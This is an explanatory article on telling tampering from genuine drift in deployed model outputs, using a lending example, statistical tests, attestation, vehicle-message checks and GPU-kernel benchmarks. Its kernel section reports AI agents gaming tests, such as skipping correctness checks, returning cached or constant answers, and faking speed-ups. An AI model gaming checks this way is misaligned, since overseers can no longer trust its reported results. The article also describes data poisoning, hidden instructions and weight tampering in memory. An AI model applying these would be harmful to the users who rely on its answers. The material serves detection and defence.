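# Plausibility and range checks on model outputs: telling tampering from genuine drift

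## What is a tampered output, and what else can make outputs change?

A deployed machine-learning model takes an input, such as a loan application, a photograph or a typed question, and returns an output, which may be a number, a category or text. People who run the model or rely on it may want to know whether it still gives the outputs it should. A range check tests whether an output lies between fixed or computed limits. A plausibility check tests whether an output fits other knowledge, such as its input, physical limits or the previous output. Other checks compare a set of outputs with past outputs or with the rates at which each answer normally occurs. A failed check may mean that somebody has manipulated the system, or that the applicants, the prices or the software have changed.

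Take a lender whose model handles 5,000 applications a day and approves 30% of them, which makes 1,500 approvals. Group A makes up 60% of the applicants, and the model approves 20% of them. Group B makes up the other 40%, and the model approves 45%. The overall rate is the weighted sum of the two:

0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.12 + 0.18 = 0.30

Now suppose that the daily count rises to 1,650 approvals, or 33%. Each of the following causes would be enough.

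| Cause | Definition | What happened at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | A deliberate, unauthorised change to a model, its data, its instructions, its serving or its results that alters what users receive | A bribed employee turns 150 rejections a day into approvals |
| Genuine drift | A change in outputs that comes from real change in the data, or in the behaviour of the people or things the model describes | Group B grows from 40% to 52% of applicants |
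| Legitimate change | An authorised change to the model or its serving, such as an update, a new setting or different hardware | The credit committee lowers the cut-off score, and 150 more applicants a day clear it |
| Fault | An unintended technical error, such as a bug or a broken data feed, that alters outputs | A payroll feed counts some bonuses twice, which lifts 150 more applicants a day over the cut-off |

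Counting by group would help with the second row, because the approval rates within the groups stay at 20% and 45%. It may not help with the other rows, because the employee, the committee and the payroll feed could all cause the same 150 people to be approved. An intruder who lowers the cut-off by ten points produces the same decisions as the committee would by making the same edit. *Security and Privacy*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon University textbook on machine learning in software products, defines integrity as restricting the creation and modification of information to those with authority to do it. Evidence of that authority is found in change records and minutes, not in the outputs.

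### Three kinds of genuine drift

Statisticians describe drift with two variables. Here, x is everything on an application, and y is the true outcome, whether the applicant would repay. P(x) is the distribution of applications, P(y) is the share of applicants who would repay, and P(y|x) is the probability of repayment given a particular application.

- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. The lender advertises in a new region and group B grows, but an applicant with a given record is as good a risk as before.
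- **Label shift:** P(y) changes while P(x|y), the way good and bad risks look on paper, stays the same. More of the applicants are now people who would default.
- **Concept drift:** P(y|x) changes. A large local employer closes, and applicants with the same income and history as last year's now default more often.

The categories overlap because, by Bayes' rule, a label shift normally changes P(y|x) too. The term "label shift" is therefore best kept for cases where P(x|y) stays the same.

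Not all of these shifts change the outputs. A fixed model computes its answer from x alone, so its approval rate can change only if P(x) changes. Covariate shift changes P(x) directly, and label shift changes it indirectly. Suppose 80% of applicants would repay, and the model approves 35% of those and 10% of the rest. The approval rate is 0.80 × 0.35 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 30%. If the share who would repay falls to 70%, the approval rate falls to 27.5%, even though nobody has changed the model. Pure concept drift, with P(x) constant, doesn't change the outputs. The lender still approves 1,500 people a day but loses more money on them, and a check on outputs can't detect the drift until the lender retrains the model on the new defaults.

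Official guidance uses "drift" more loosely. *AI Data Security* (2025), issued by the US National Security Agency (NSA) with the FBI and partner agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, defines data drift as change in the statistical properties of the input data. Its examples include a type of malware that is new to an anti-virus model, and a company merger that makes normal patterns of data access look like threats. Another is an upstream system that switches from miles to kilometres. Only the software has changed in that case, so the switch is a fault if nobody meant it to reach the model. The distinction matters because the usual remedy for drift is retraining, and retraining on mislabelled kilometres teaches the model the error. The guidance also gives a rule of thumb for using the speed of a change to tell drift from deliberate poisoning.

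### Where tampering can happen

Tampering can happen at any stage from collecting the training data to displaying the output, and the stage strongly affects how the outputs look.

**Training data.** An attacker can poison a model by placing false records in its training data. *Security and Privacy* separates untargeted poisoning, which makes a model inaccurate in general, from targeted poisoning, which flips the prediction for one chosen input and can take only a few mislabelled records. At the lender, some invented loans marked as repaid might teach the model to approve anyone who names a certain employer, and the daily approval rate would hardly change. NSA estimates that effectively poisoning some web-based image collections costs roughly $1,000, and in one case $60.

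Cruder poisoning is easier to see. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations, was producing antisemitic statements within twenty-four hours of its release in 2016, after what Microsoft called a coordinated attack. The usual defence is to discard outliers from the training data, but this can also remove evidence of genuine drift, because the first records of a new kind of customer are outliers too. The *Security and Privacy* chapter warns developers to balance removing outliers against recognising change that is consistent across many users.

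A model stores what it learned in training in its weights, the numbers it uses to turn inputs into outputs. Someone can change the weights without retraining the model, and the change takes effect at the next answer. It may make all the model's answers worse, or alter answers on one subject and leave the others nearly the same.

**Instructions.** A language model usually receives standing instructions from its operator before the user's question. The lender's equivalent is the cut-off score and the rules around it. Tampering with instructions tends to push many outputs in the same direction because they apply to every case, though an instruction can also be limited to a narrow condition. Network Security Magazine's *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) describes a flaw, disclosed by Oasis Security, that could have let an attacker insert hidden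 instructions into a model running on a user's own computer. Nobody had reported any exploitation of the flaw by 25 August 2026.

**Live inputs.** The model is intact and computes correctly, but an attacker has doctored its input. *Security and Privacy* describes the attacker as looking for a small change δ to an input x such that f(x + δ) = o, where f is the model and o is the output the attacker wants. With language models, the change can be a hidden instruction, such as small print in an image telling a moderation model to answer "no". Normally only the doctored cases are affected. It is less clear how often this happens outside laboratories. Spammers have misspelled words to get past filters since the early days of spam filtering, but according to the same chapter, nearly all the sophisticated examples came from academics. People can also change a model's inputs without tampering. A loan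 applicant who forges a payslip has tampered with the data, but one who pays off a credit card to improve the score has changed real behaviour, and if thousands do the same, the lender faces genuine drift.

**Serving.** An outside party may own the computers and software that run the model. *CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) considers one that saves effort by returning random results, or old results from other inputs, instead of running the model. A language model provider can likewise save money by answering from a cheaper model than the one it advertises. Such outputs may look ordinary as a set even though they are wrong for their particular inputs.

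**Delivery.** Somebody can alter a result in a database or on the network after the model has computed it, as the bribed employee does. The model rejected those 150 applicants, and any record the employee cannot change still shows the rejections.

### The Eclypsium demonstration

On 29 October 2026 the security firm Eclypsium published a report demonstrating attacks on a model's weights that start from the infrastructure the model runs on. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, writes that the report describes a running model as dependent on layers of software, firmware and management processors, and that an attacker could use any of them to bias the results. CNN first reported the research, and Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, summarised it as a way to make chatbots give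 faulty and dangerous answers.

Scripps News, which carried the CNN story, reports that the researchers altered a model's weights in the memory of the machine running it, which vastly increased the probability the model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. It also reports that when a user asked about chest pain, the model on the tampered hardware advised staying at home instead of going to hospital. Eclypsium says that the attack takes less than a minute and that the user notices nothing. However, the attacker needs access to particular parts of the data centre's equipment, and certain security settings have to be off.

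Eclypsium used an Nvidia platform and says other makers' hardware is open to the same kind of attack. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that the company "did not identify anything the industry wasn't previously aware of" and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. The spokesperson disputed that the scenarios were new but did not dispute that the answers were altered. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), Eclypsium's own announcement, says Nvidia took part in the work. *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, by Nvidia's security researchers, also reports 18 vulnerabilities in the firmware of the small computers that manage servers remotely.

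On its *AI Infrastructure* page, Eclypsium markets a platform for verifying this kind of hardware, so it gains if customers think the danger is urgent. But two independent hardware specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN called them credible. It seems fair to accept that altered weights can change chosen answers without the user noticing, and to leave open how many well-configured data centres are exposed.

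The Taiwan forecast is hard to check because a raised probability still lies between 0 and 1, so it passes a range check. An analyst who kept last week's forecast would see the jump, but a real crisis in the Taiwan Strait would make an untouched model's forecast jump too. A model can also give a wrong answer when nothing has changed. The CNN story also describes a chatbot that, with no suggestion of tampering, falsely reported nuclear components aboard a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026. The error almost led the US military to board the ship.

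### What cryptography can prove

The more direct way to look for tampering is to check whether the file itself has changed. A cryptographic hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single weight in the file gives a different code, and finding another file with the same code is infeasible in practice. If today's hash matches one from a trusted record, the file hasn't changed since that hash was recorded. A digital signature also identifies the signer, since only the holder of a secret key could have produced it. The NSA recommends both for training data, with each revision signed by the person who made it.

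Hardware attestation extends the idea from files to machines. *Attestation in the age of AI*, from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, describes a process in which the manufacturer vouches for each device's identity before shipping it, the device produces signed claims about itself, and a verifier compares those claims with a policy. A customer can then confirm that a remote server is genuine and, if the claims cover it, learn which software it has loaded.

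Where they apply, such proofs are far stronger than any output check. A hash check does not raise a false alarm just because the applicants have changed. But while a hash proves that something is unchanged and a signature proves where it came from, neither shows whether it was sound to begin with. If the lender's training data contained invented loans before anyone signed it, the signature will still verify. The NSA similarly notes that content credentials, the signed records of where a picture or text came from, do not let a reader determine whether the content is true.

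A hash of the weights file on disk would still match after an attack like Eclypsium's, which altered the copy loaded in memory. Attestation would help if its claims showed that the memory protections were on, but it would miss anything that wasn't measured. Tampering with a live input leaves the model unchanged, so integrity checks on the model would not detect it.

Finally, many users have no model files to hash. A customer who uses a language model through an API (an interface through which programs send requests to the provider's computers) never holds the weights, and a rejected loan applicant sees only a letter. Unless the provider offers attestation that covers the model itself, the outputs are the only evidence these people have.

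When the machine running a model cannot be inspected, how much someone can tell about tampering from the outputs depends on preparation. In CheckNet, a method from Comiter and colleagues, the model's owner builds in two checks before handing the model to an outside party. The first trains a small function to predict, from the input, a short code that the true output should yield, and rejects a result if its code differs too much from the prediction. The second widens the model's last layer to many output values, in which secret, overlapping sets each give the same classification. An attacker who tries to change the answer does not know which values to alter, so the sets begin to disagree.

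The researchers tested both checks together on two image classifiers and measured detection by AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of honest from false results. The AUC was 0.98 and 0.99 for random outputs and 0.95 and 0.97 for deliberately changed classifications, but only 0.88 and 0.87 for replayed outputs, which are genuine results from other images. The secret sets still agree with one another in a replay, so only the comparison with the input can expose it.

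## How do range and plausibility checks on a single output work?

Checks on a single output differ mainly in how much knowledge they require. A program can test whether a field contains a number without knowing anything about lending, but it needs a nurse's application to test whether $40,000 is a sensible loan for her. In the examples below, the lender's model gives each applicant a score from 0 to 1,000, approves everyone who scores at least 600, and proposes a loan amount.

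### Kinds of check and the knowledge they need

The simplest check needs only the specification of the output. At the lender, the decision must be "approve" or "reject", and the score must be a whole number. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller version to test AI-written kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors (GPUs). Its test software requires an array of the right shape and data type. It rejects infinite values, entries that are not numbers, and all-zero arrays when the correct answer is not all zeros. It also accepts only ordinary arrays, because some kernels returned a placeholder that delayed the calculation until the software compared the output with the correct answer, so the calculation wasn't timed. Checks on type and format catch many faults, as well as attackers who overwrite results with blanks or garbage, but they miss wrong answers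 that are well formed.

Fixed limits come from law, physics or policy. A law may cap the interest rate, a probability cannot exceed 1, and the lender's policy may cap loans at $50,000. A $500,000 loan then raises an alarm, whether an attacker set the amount too high or a bug turned cents into dollars. But a fixed limit has to allow the most extreme honest case, so it is loose for everybody else, and a $49,000 loan to somebody who should have received nothing still passes.

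Limits that depend on the input can be tighter. If policy also caps each loan at half the applicant's yearly income, a $40,000 loan to someone who earns $30,000 passes the general limit but breaks the personal one of $15,000. Physics can supply such limits too. Stanford Scaling Intelligence's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update to a set of kernel-writing tasks, works out the shortest possible time for multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices on an Nvidia H100 GPU, with two bytes per number:

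- Calculation: 2 × 4,096³ ≈ 137 billion operations, at 990 trillion per second, take about 0.138 milliseconds.
- Moving the data: 3 × 4,096² × 2 ≈ 100 million bytes, at 3.35 trillion per second, take about 0.03 milliseconds.

The GPU can do both at once, so the longer of the two times is the minimum, and a reported time below 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong. Smaller matrices would have a lower minimum. But someone can move an input-dependent limit by doctoring the input. For example, an applicant who forges a payslip for $90,000 raises the personal cap to $45,000.

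A yes-or-no decision has no size to limit, but a check can examine how the model reached it. Devos, Perini and colleagues describe such a check in *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*. It works on models that add up the answers of many decision trees, a type that would suit the lender. Each tree sorts an applicant into one of its end points, or leaves. The method records the leaf reached in every tree and finds the most similar record among correctly classified past examples with the same predicted answer. The score is the number of trees in which the two records differ, and a high score means an unusual combination of leaves. Most possible combinations never occur in the training data. On a housing dataset of 20,600 examples, for example, a model with just eight small trees had 385,214 possible combinations.

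The researchers made small changes to inputs to flip the model's answer, and their method distinguished the altered inputs from normal ones better than competing detectors did. Half of the inputs in each test set were altered, a far larger share than a lender is likely to see. The method would presumably also flag honest applicants unlike earlier ones, and it cannot detect the bribed employee, who acts after the trees have produced their output.

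A limit on change compares an output with the previous one for the same person or thing. Medical laboratories use this method on patients' results and call it a delta check. If an applicant scored 540 in March and 790 in April, the jump is worth investigating even though both scores are possible. The check catches sudden edits but misses an error that was present from the start and stays constant. It also misses an error that grows slowly. With a limit of 30 points a month, somebody could add 250 points in nine months without exceeding it. Most of the lender's applicants apply only once, so they have no previous score to compare.

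The last check compares the output with that of a second model or sensor. The lender could run a simple scorecard beside its main model and flag any applicant whose two scores differ by more than 150 points. Lin and colleagues compare each kernel's outputs with those of a reference program on several random inputs. They set the permitted difference by running the reference repeatedly and adding a 25% margin. This check catches tampering that affects only one of the two systems, but a forged payslip distorts both results, and poisoned training data may do the same if both models were trained on it. When the two disagree, the check does not show which is wrong.

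### Setting limits from past outputs

Often there is no legal or physical limit, so the operator has to compute one from past outputs. The simplest way is to use quantiles. If the lender sets its limits at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of last year's loan amounts, 1% of those loans fall outside, and about 1% of this year's will too if nothing changes. The operator therefore chooses the false-alarm rate in advance. The limits are unreliable when there is little data, because the 99.5th percentile of 200 loans depends on the largest one or two. If an attacker inflated more than 0.5% of last year's loans, those loans may have set the upper limit.

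Another common rule is the mean plus or minus three standard deviations. It fails badly when the past outputs contain a wild value. Take nine loans, in thousands of dollars, of which the last is false:

8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 95

The mean is 20 and the standard deviation is 28.2, so the upper limit is about 104.5 and the false loan passes. The false loan raises the mean and inflates the standard deviation even more. No value in a set of nine can lie more than 2.67 standard deviations from the mean, so this three-standard-deviation rule could never flag any of them.

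The median is far harder to move. Here it is 11. The distances of the nine loans from it are 3, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 84, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 1. The limits are

median ± k × MAD

where the operator chooses k. For bell-shaped data, 1.4826 × MAD is about one standard deviation, so k = 4.45 corresponds to the three-standard-deviation rule. That gives limits of about 6.6 and 15.4, and only the false loan falls outside. The median and the MAD stay usable as long as fewer than half of the values are corrupt. They have their own problems, though. If more than half of all loans are for exactly $10,000, the MAD is zero and every other amount raises an alarm. Loan amounts also tend to have a long upper tail, which symmetrical limits fit poorly. Taking logarithms first often helps.

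Conformal prediction gives limits that depend on the input and come with a guarantee. Suppose the lender keeps a trusted model that uses the application to predict the amount the main model should propose.

1. Take n past cases that are free of tampering and that the trusted model did not see in training.
2. For each case, compute the error s = |y − ŷ|, where y is the amount the main model proposed and ŷ is the trusted model's prediction.
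3. Choose a tolerable false-alarm rate α. Put the errors in order and let q be the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Flag a new output y if it lies outside ŷ ± q.

With n = 999 and α = 0.01, q is the 990th smallest error. If q is $2,000 and the trusted model predicts $11,000, any amount from $9,000 to $13,000 passes. An honest output falls inside the limits with probability at least 1 − α. This holds for any data distribution and any trusted model, though a poor model makes the limits wider.

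The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the old cases and the new one would be equally probable in any order. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it falls among the lowest 990 at least 99% of the time. Genuine drift breaks this assumption. If the lender advertises in a new region, the new applicants are no longer exchangeable with the old, and more than 1% of untampered outputs may raise an alarm. The 1% is also an average over all applicants, so a small group can have a much higher false alarm rate. The guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed tampering. An attacker who adds $1,500 to a loan that would have matched the trusted model's prediction stays inside the limits.

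### Evidence from vehicle-to-vehicle messages

Researchers have tested such rules on the short messages in which cars broadcast their position and speed to each other. The messages carry digital signatures, but an attacker who controls a car with a valid key can sign a false position. Plausibility checks are meant to catch such false messages. *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) cites a technical report from the European standards body ETSI, which defines these checks as "non-cryptographic measures" that use rules to judge a message.

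van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl (2018), in *VeReMi*, published the first public dataset for comparing these checks. It holds 225 simulations of 100 seconds of Luxembourg traffic, with between 35 and 519 vehicles. The simulations cover five attacks, three traffic densities and three shares of attackers (10%, 20% and 30%), with five repetitions of each combination. The researchers then ran four checks on every message received, with a range of thresholds for each. Three of them behaved as follows:

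| What the attacker sends | Reception range: is the claimed position close enough to hear? | Speed: does the movement fit the claimed speed? | Distance moved: has the car moved at all? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same fixed position every time | Good | Poor | Good |
| The true position plus a constant offset | Weak | Very poor | Useless |
| A random position anywhere in the area | Good | Good | Useless |
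| A random position near the true one | Weak | Good with a strict threshold | Useless |
| True positions at first, then one position repeated as if the car had stopped | Weak | Good with a strict threshold | Good, especially in dense traffic |

The fourth check flags unknown cars that suddenly appear close by. It did not beat the other three in any scenario.

Limits on change can fail completely against a constant offset. If the attacker adds the same displacement d to positions p₁ and p₂, the apparent movement is (p₂ + d) − (p₁ + d) = p₂ − p₁, which is the true movement. In dense traffic with 30% attackers, 30% of the distance-moved check's alarms concerned attackers' messages, whatever the threshold, which is no better than flagging messages at random. The reception-range check did little better because the offset was only about 292 metres. With that offset, a car 200 metres away seems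 to be between 92 and 492 metres away, so it passes a 500-metre limit.

The speed check also raised alarms for cars that were sending genuine data. It compares a car's claimed speed with its average speed since its last message, one second earlier, and the two differ when the car brakes for a traffic light. Braking hard at 8 metres per second squared, for example, gives a difference of 4 metres per second, which exceeds the strictest threshold of 2.5. A looser threshold would avoid this alarm but miss more false positions.

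Some of these errors come from using one limit everywhere. *Context-Aware Misbehavior Detection Scheme for Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2019) argues that preset thresholds cause false alarms or missed attacks because radio range depends on the surroundings. In its scheme, each vehicle learns limits from the distances at which its neighbours appear, using a Hampel filter, a standard method based on the median and the MAD. However, a vehicle surrounded by attackers could learn the wrong limits.

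Later datasets cover more attacks. According to *A Survey on Machine Learning-based Misbehavior Detection Systems* (2022), the VeReMi Extension adds false speeds, delayed and replayed messages, and a faked traffic jam, among others. *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes VeReMi NextGen, which has 15 attacks and several driver profiles. The profiles matter because an aggressive driver's honest messages may break limits that suit a calm driver. VeReMi and its Extension are simulations, so they can show which false messages a rule detects but not how often anyone sends them. According to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems*, a single failed check most likely does not establish misbehaviour, and a detector has to follow a sender's failures over time.

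### Evidence from AI-written GPU code

The run times of GPU kernels have a hard physical limit, so they should be easy to range-check. In tests of AI-written kernels, software checks each kernel's answers and times it against PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. The false results come from kernels that exploit the test, not from an outside intruder.

The best-known case is Sakana AI, which claimed that its "AI CUDA Engineer" made code 10 to 100 times faster than plain PyTorch. Outsiders could not confirm the gains. In February 2025, the company admitted that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check (Hackster.io, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025). *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up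 by the company's own researchers, found fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times on KernelBench tasks. When the researchers excluded the tasks with exploitable flaws, their system's average speed-up fell from 3.13 to 1.49 times. Some of that fall may reflect real gains on the excluded tasks, but the fake speed-ups clearly contributed to it.

*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports speed-ups of more than 1,000 times in early runs, and explains how a kernel can return stored answers after its first run and still pass the correctness check. Speed-ups this large are easy to doubt, so it is more useful to know how many false results a hardware limit catches when the claimed speed-ups are smaller.

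In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026) at Nvidia had three OpenAI models optimise kernels for 59 KernelBench problems, then screened the results in three ways. One program flagged any run time more than 10% below the minimum the hardware allows. The margin allowed for measurement noise. A language model compared each kernel's code with the reference program and a description of the required work. Another program flagged kernels that only called existing library functions. These kernels were valid but outside the purpose of the test.

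The hardware limit flagged few of the cheating kernels because most were not fast enough to exceed it. The language model flagged many more, including kernels that returned a constant answer, skipped a step, or computed part of the result and filled the rest with zeros. In the worst-affected setup, the average speed-up was 5.34 times before screening and 2.85 times after it. The hardware limit corresponded to an average speed-up of 7.46 times, so false speed-ups could be large without exceeding it. These figures depend on what the language model classified as cheating.

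Lin and colleagues, also at Nvidia, had an AI system optimise kernels for 235 problems and flagged 14.5% of its submissions for exploiting the test. They relied on checks during the run and code reviews, and treated a time below the hardware limit as a reason to investigate both the kernel and the limit. The limit can be wrong because their method calculates it from the size of the data, not its values, so a legitimate kernel that takes advantage of repeated values could beat it.

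A speed-up can also be misleading because of the baseline it is measured against. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) reports that the best model's speed-up fell from 1.43 times to 0.88 times, slower than PyTorch, once PyTorch could use a faster number format that the hardware supports. A speed-up of 1.43 times is modest and breaks no physical limit.

### When every answer is a permitted value

The lender's approvals are harder to check than run times. A decision has two permitted values, and the model properly returns "approve" 1,500 times a day. When the bribed employee turns 150 rejections into approvals, each one still has the right type and a permitted value. A range check on the decision alone can't flag them without also flagging the 1,500 proper approvals.

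More information helps in some versions of the case. If the lender keeps the scores where the employee cannot alter them, a simple check that nobody scoring below 600 is approved finds all 150 fraudulent approvals. It finds none if an intruder has lowered the cut-off and the check uses the new value, or if the applicants raised their scores to 600 with forged payslips. A second model would disagree with some of the approvals, but an attacker can choose applicants who narrowly missed the cut-off, where two untampered models often disagree. The lender rejects 3,500 people a day, so there may be many such applicants. The total of 1,650 approvals is still visible, but judging whether it is suspicious requires tests on many outputs together.

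## How are outputs compared with base rates and past distributions?

To judge a day's total of 1,650 approvals, the lender needs a baseline of stored past outputs or rates. It also needs a test that calculates how often an untampered model would differ from that baseline by at least that much.

### Choosing a baseline

Most detectors compare a recent window of outputs with a reference window. The reference window can stay fixed, grow as data arrive, or slide forward at a constant length (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2025, *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*).

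The lender's fixed baseline might be the three months after it validated the model. An attacker who arrives later cannot change those figures if the lender stores them safely. But a fixed baseline does not adjust for genuine drift. Incomes, prices and advertising change, so after two years the model's outputs may differ from the baseline almost every day even though nobody has tampered with anything.

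A rolling baseline, such as the last 30 days, adjusts to these changes, but it also adjusts to tampering. If somebody raises the approval rate from 30% to 30.5% and keeps it there, the baseline reaches 30.5% after 30 days and the difference disappears.

Seasonal businesses often compare a month with the same month last year. This avoids an alarm every December, but the two figures can also differ because of a year's drift. One remedy is to add last year's change between the two months to this year's earlier month. If the lender approved 29% last November, 32% last December and 30% this November, it might expect about 33% this December. That estimate is rough because it relies on a single earlier December.

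Choosing the right window length can also account for shorter cycles. Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network by comparing pressure readings from two consecutive windows. With one-day windows, the method flagged weekends, when people use water differently. With one-week windows, both contained a weekend, so the weekly cycle cancelled out and the method mainly flagged the leak. The lender could compare whole weeks, or Mondays with Mondays.

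Short windows react faster and long windows give steadier estimates, but no window length is quite right when a change is gradual. *The Window Dilemma* (Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl, 2026) illustrates this with a quantity whose average climbs steadily. If it climbs from 0 to 10, cutting the record in half gives averages of about 2.5 and 7.5, which differ by only half the real change. Moving the cut towards one end makes the estimate for that end more accurate and the estimate for the other end less accurate.

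### Testing a rate

The simplest test asks whether one day's approvals fit a baseline rate. If the model approves each of n applicants independently with probability p, the number of approvals X follows a binomial distribution:

P(X ≥ x) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = x to n

With thousands of applicants, it is easier to count standard deviations:

z = (x − np) / √(np(1 − p))

For the lender, the standard deviation is √(5,000 × 0.30 × 0.70) ≈ 32.4 approvals, or 0.65 percentage points. The 1,650 approvals are 4.6 standard deviations above the expected 1,500, and chance alone would produce at least that many on about two days in a million. A bribed employee who changes 150 rejections to approvals each day would therefore be detectable on the first day.

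An employee who changes only 25 denials a day to approvals is hard to detect this way. Expected approvals rise from 1,500 to 1,525, which raises the approval rate by 0.5 percentage points, or 0.77 standard deviations. More than one in five days without tampering have at least 1,525 approvals. If the lender investigates only days more than three standard deviations above the mean, it has about a 1.3% chance of noticing the tampering on any given day.

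These figures assume that applications are independent. An advertising campaign can bring in many similar people at once, which makes daily rates vary more even without tampering. The lender should also compute the standard deviation of its past daily rates and use that instead of 0.65 points if it is larger.

When there are more than two possible answers, Pearson's chi-squared test compares all their counts together:

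X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Here O is the observed count of an answer and E is the count that the baseline predicts. Suppose the lender normally makes 450 small, 750 medium and 300 large loans a day, and today it made 450, 690 and 360. The total is still 1,500, so the approval rate looks normal, but X² = 0 + 60²/750 + 60²/300 = 16.8. With three categories, chance alone would produce a value above 5.99 on 5% of days, and a value of 16.8 or more on about two days in 10,000. Somebody may be turning medium loans into large ones, or customers may want to borrow more.

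### The population stability index

Banks more often use the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, call the most widely used measure of its kind. The analyst sorts the outputs into bins and computes

PSI = Σ (P − q) × ln(P / q)

where q is a bin's share in the baseline and P its share now. By custom, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and anything higher a substantial one. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people use these limits without reference to how often they cause false alarms or miss real shifts.

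The lender can see the problem with just two bins, "approve" and "reject". Suppose approvals rise from 30% to 35%:

PSI = 0.05 × ln(0.35/0.30) − 0.05 × ln(0.65/0.70) ≈ 0.011

The rise of 250 approvals is 7.7 standard deviations, which would happen by chance on fewer than one day in a trillion. Yet the PSI is only about a ninth of the customary warning level of 0.1. The approval rate would have to reach 45% before the PSI passed that level.

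The PSI does not account for sample size. For small shifts from a fixed baseline, it is roughly the chi-squared statistic divided by the sample size (X²/n), so the same value is stronger evidence of a shift in a larger sample. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) reports that fixed limits in banking lead analysts to rebuild models too often when samples are small and not often enough when they are large. Its alternative, based on the chi-squared statistic, sets limits according to the sample size, the number of bins and the size of shift the bank will tolerate.

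Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with census data. Each day's batch was a random sample of the reference data, so every alarm was false. With ten bins and a limit of 0.2, the population stability index (PSI) raised alarms on all 30 days with batches of 50, on 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than two with batches of 200. Chance explains much of this, because with ten bins and a batch of n, the average PSI is roughly 9/n when nothing has changed, or 0.18 for a batch of 50.

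Analysts can set a better limit by simulation, using the steps in the review by du Pisanie and colleagues. The analyst draws many samples of the right size from the baseline shares, computes the PSI of each, and takes a high percentile of the results as the limit. For the lender's two bins and 5,000 applications, the 99th percentile is about 0.0013, or about 1/75 of the customary limit.

The customary PSI limits make more sense for their original purpose, helping banks decide whether a scorecard still suits their customers, than for detecting tampering. A five-point shift may not justify building a new scorecard. The PSI also cannot identify causes. For example, du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new credit provider that looks up everybody's credit record for marketing. Each person's record then shows one more enquiry, so a scorecard may treat them all as riskier although their real risk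 is the same.

### Comparing whole distributions

If the lender keeps the scores as well as the decisions, it can compare their whole distribution. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test uses

D = max |F₁(s) − F₂(s)|

where F₁(s) and F₂(s) are the shares of baseline and new scores that are no higher than s, and D is the largest gap between them. Against a large baseline, 5,000 honest scores give a D above 0.019 about 5% of the time. Suppose an altered model gives almost everyone a score near the middle, while exactly 30% still reach 600. The approval rate stays the same, but D becomes large.

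The KS test is less useful against small changes or changes made after scoring. If 25 applicants forge payslips and lift their scores above the cut-off, the test statistic D changes by at most 25/5,000 = 0.005. If the employee edits decisions or an intruder lowers the cut-off, the scores do not change.

In very large samples, tests of this kind give significant results even for tiny shifts. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and the KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%. They consider the shift too small to matter and propose a measure of effect size that does not depend on the number of customers. It is 0.01 here, below the suggested limit of 0.1. Ignoring such a shift is sensible for a scorecard, but a lender looking for tampering might disagree, because 25 false approvals a day produce a shift of half a point. For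 the rise from 30% to 35%, the same measure would be about 0.11, just over the limit.

Some outputs consist of several numbers, such as a loan amount and an interest rate. An attacker who swaps interest rates between customers leaves the distribution of amounts and the distribution of rates unchanged, so separate KS tests find nothing. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the combinations. It needs a similarity function, or kernel, which is usually κ(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ). This is 1 for identical outputs and close to 0 for very different ones, with σ setting what counts as close. Then

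MMD² = (average κ within the baseline) + (average κ within the new outputs) − 2 × (average κ between the two)

If both sets come from the same distribution, outputs resemble those in the other set as much as those in their own, and the result is close to zero. To judge a larger value, the analyst pools the two sets, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a value as large. The computation grows with the square of the sample size because every output is compared with every other. The choice of kernel matters too. When Singh shifted people's ages in the census data, MMD with default settings detected almost none of the shifts, while the KS test detected the largest on up to 90% of days. These results need some caution because Singh reports that a stricter threshold greatly reduced false alarms for both tests, but the counts in the study's tables are the same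 with and without it.

In *Failing Loudly*, an influential early study, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) tested whether a classifier's own outputs can reveal that its inputs have changed. They took two collections of small images and changed the test sets by adding noise, rotating images, removing examples of one class, or making tiny adversarial changes meant to fool a classifier. They altered 10%, 50% or all of the images and gave each detector between 10 and 10,000 test images. Each detector reduced each image to a few numbers, then applied a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

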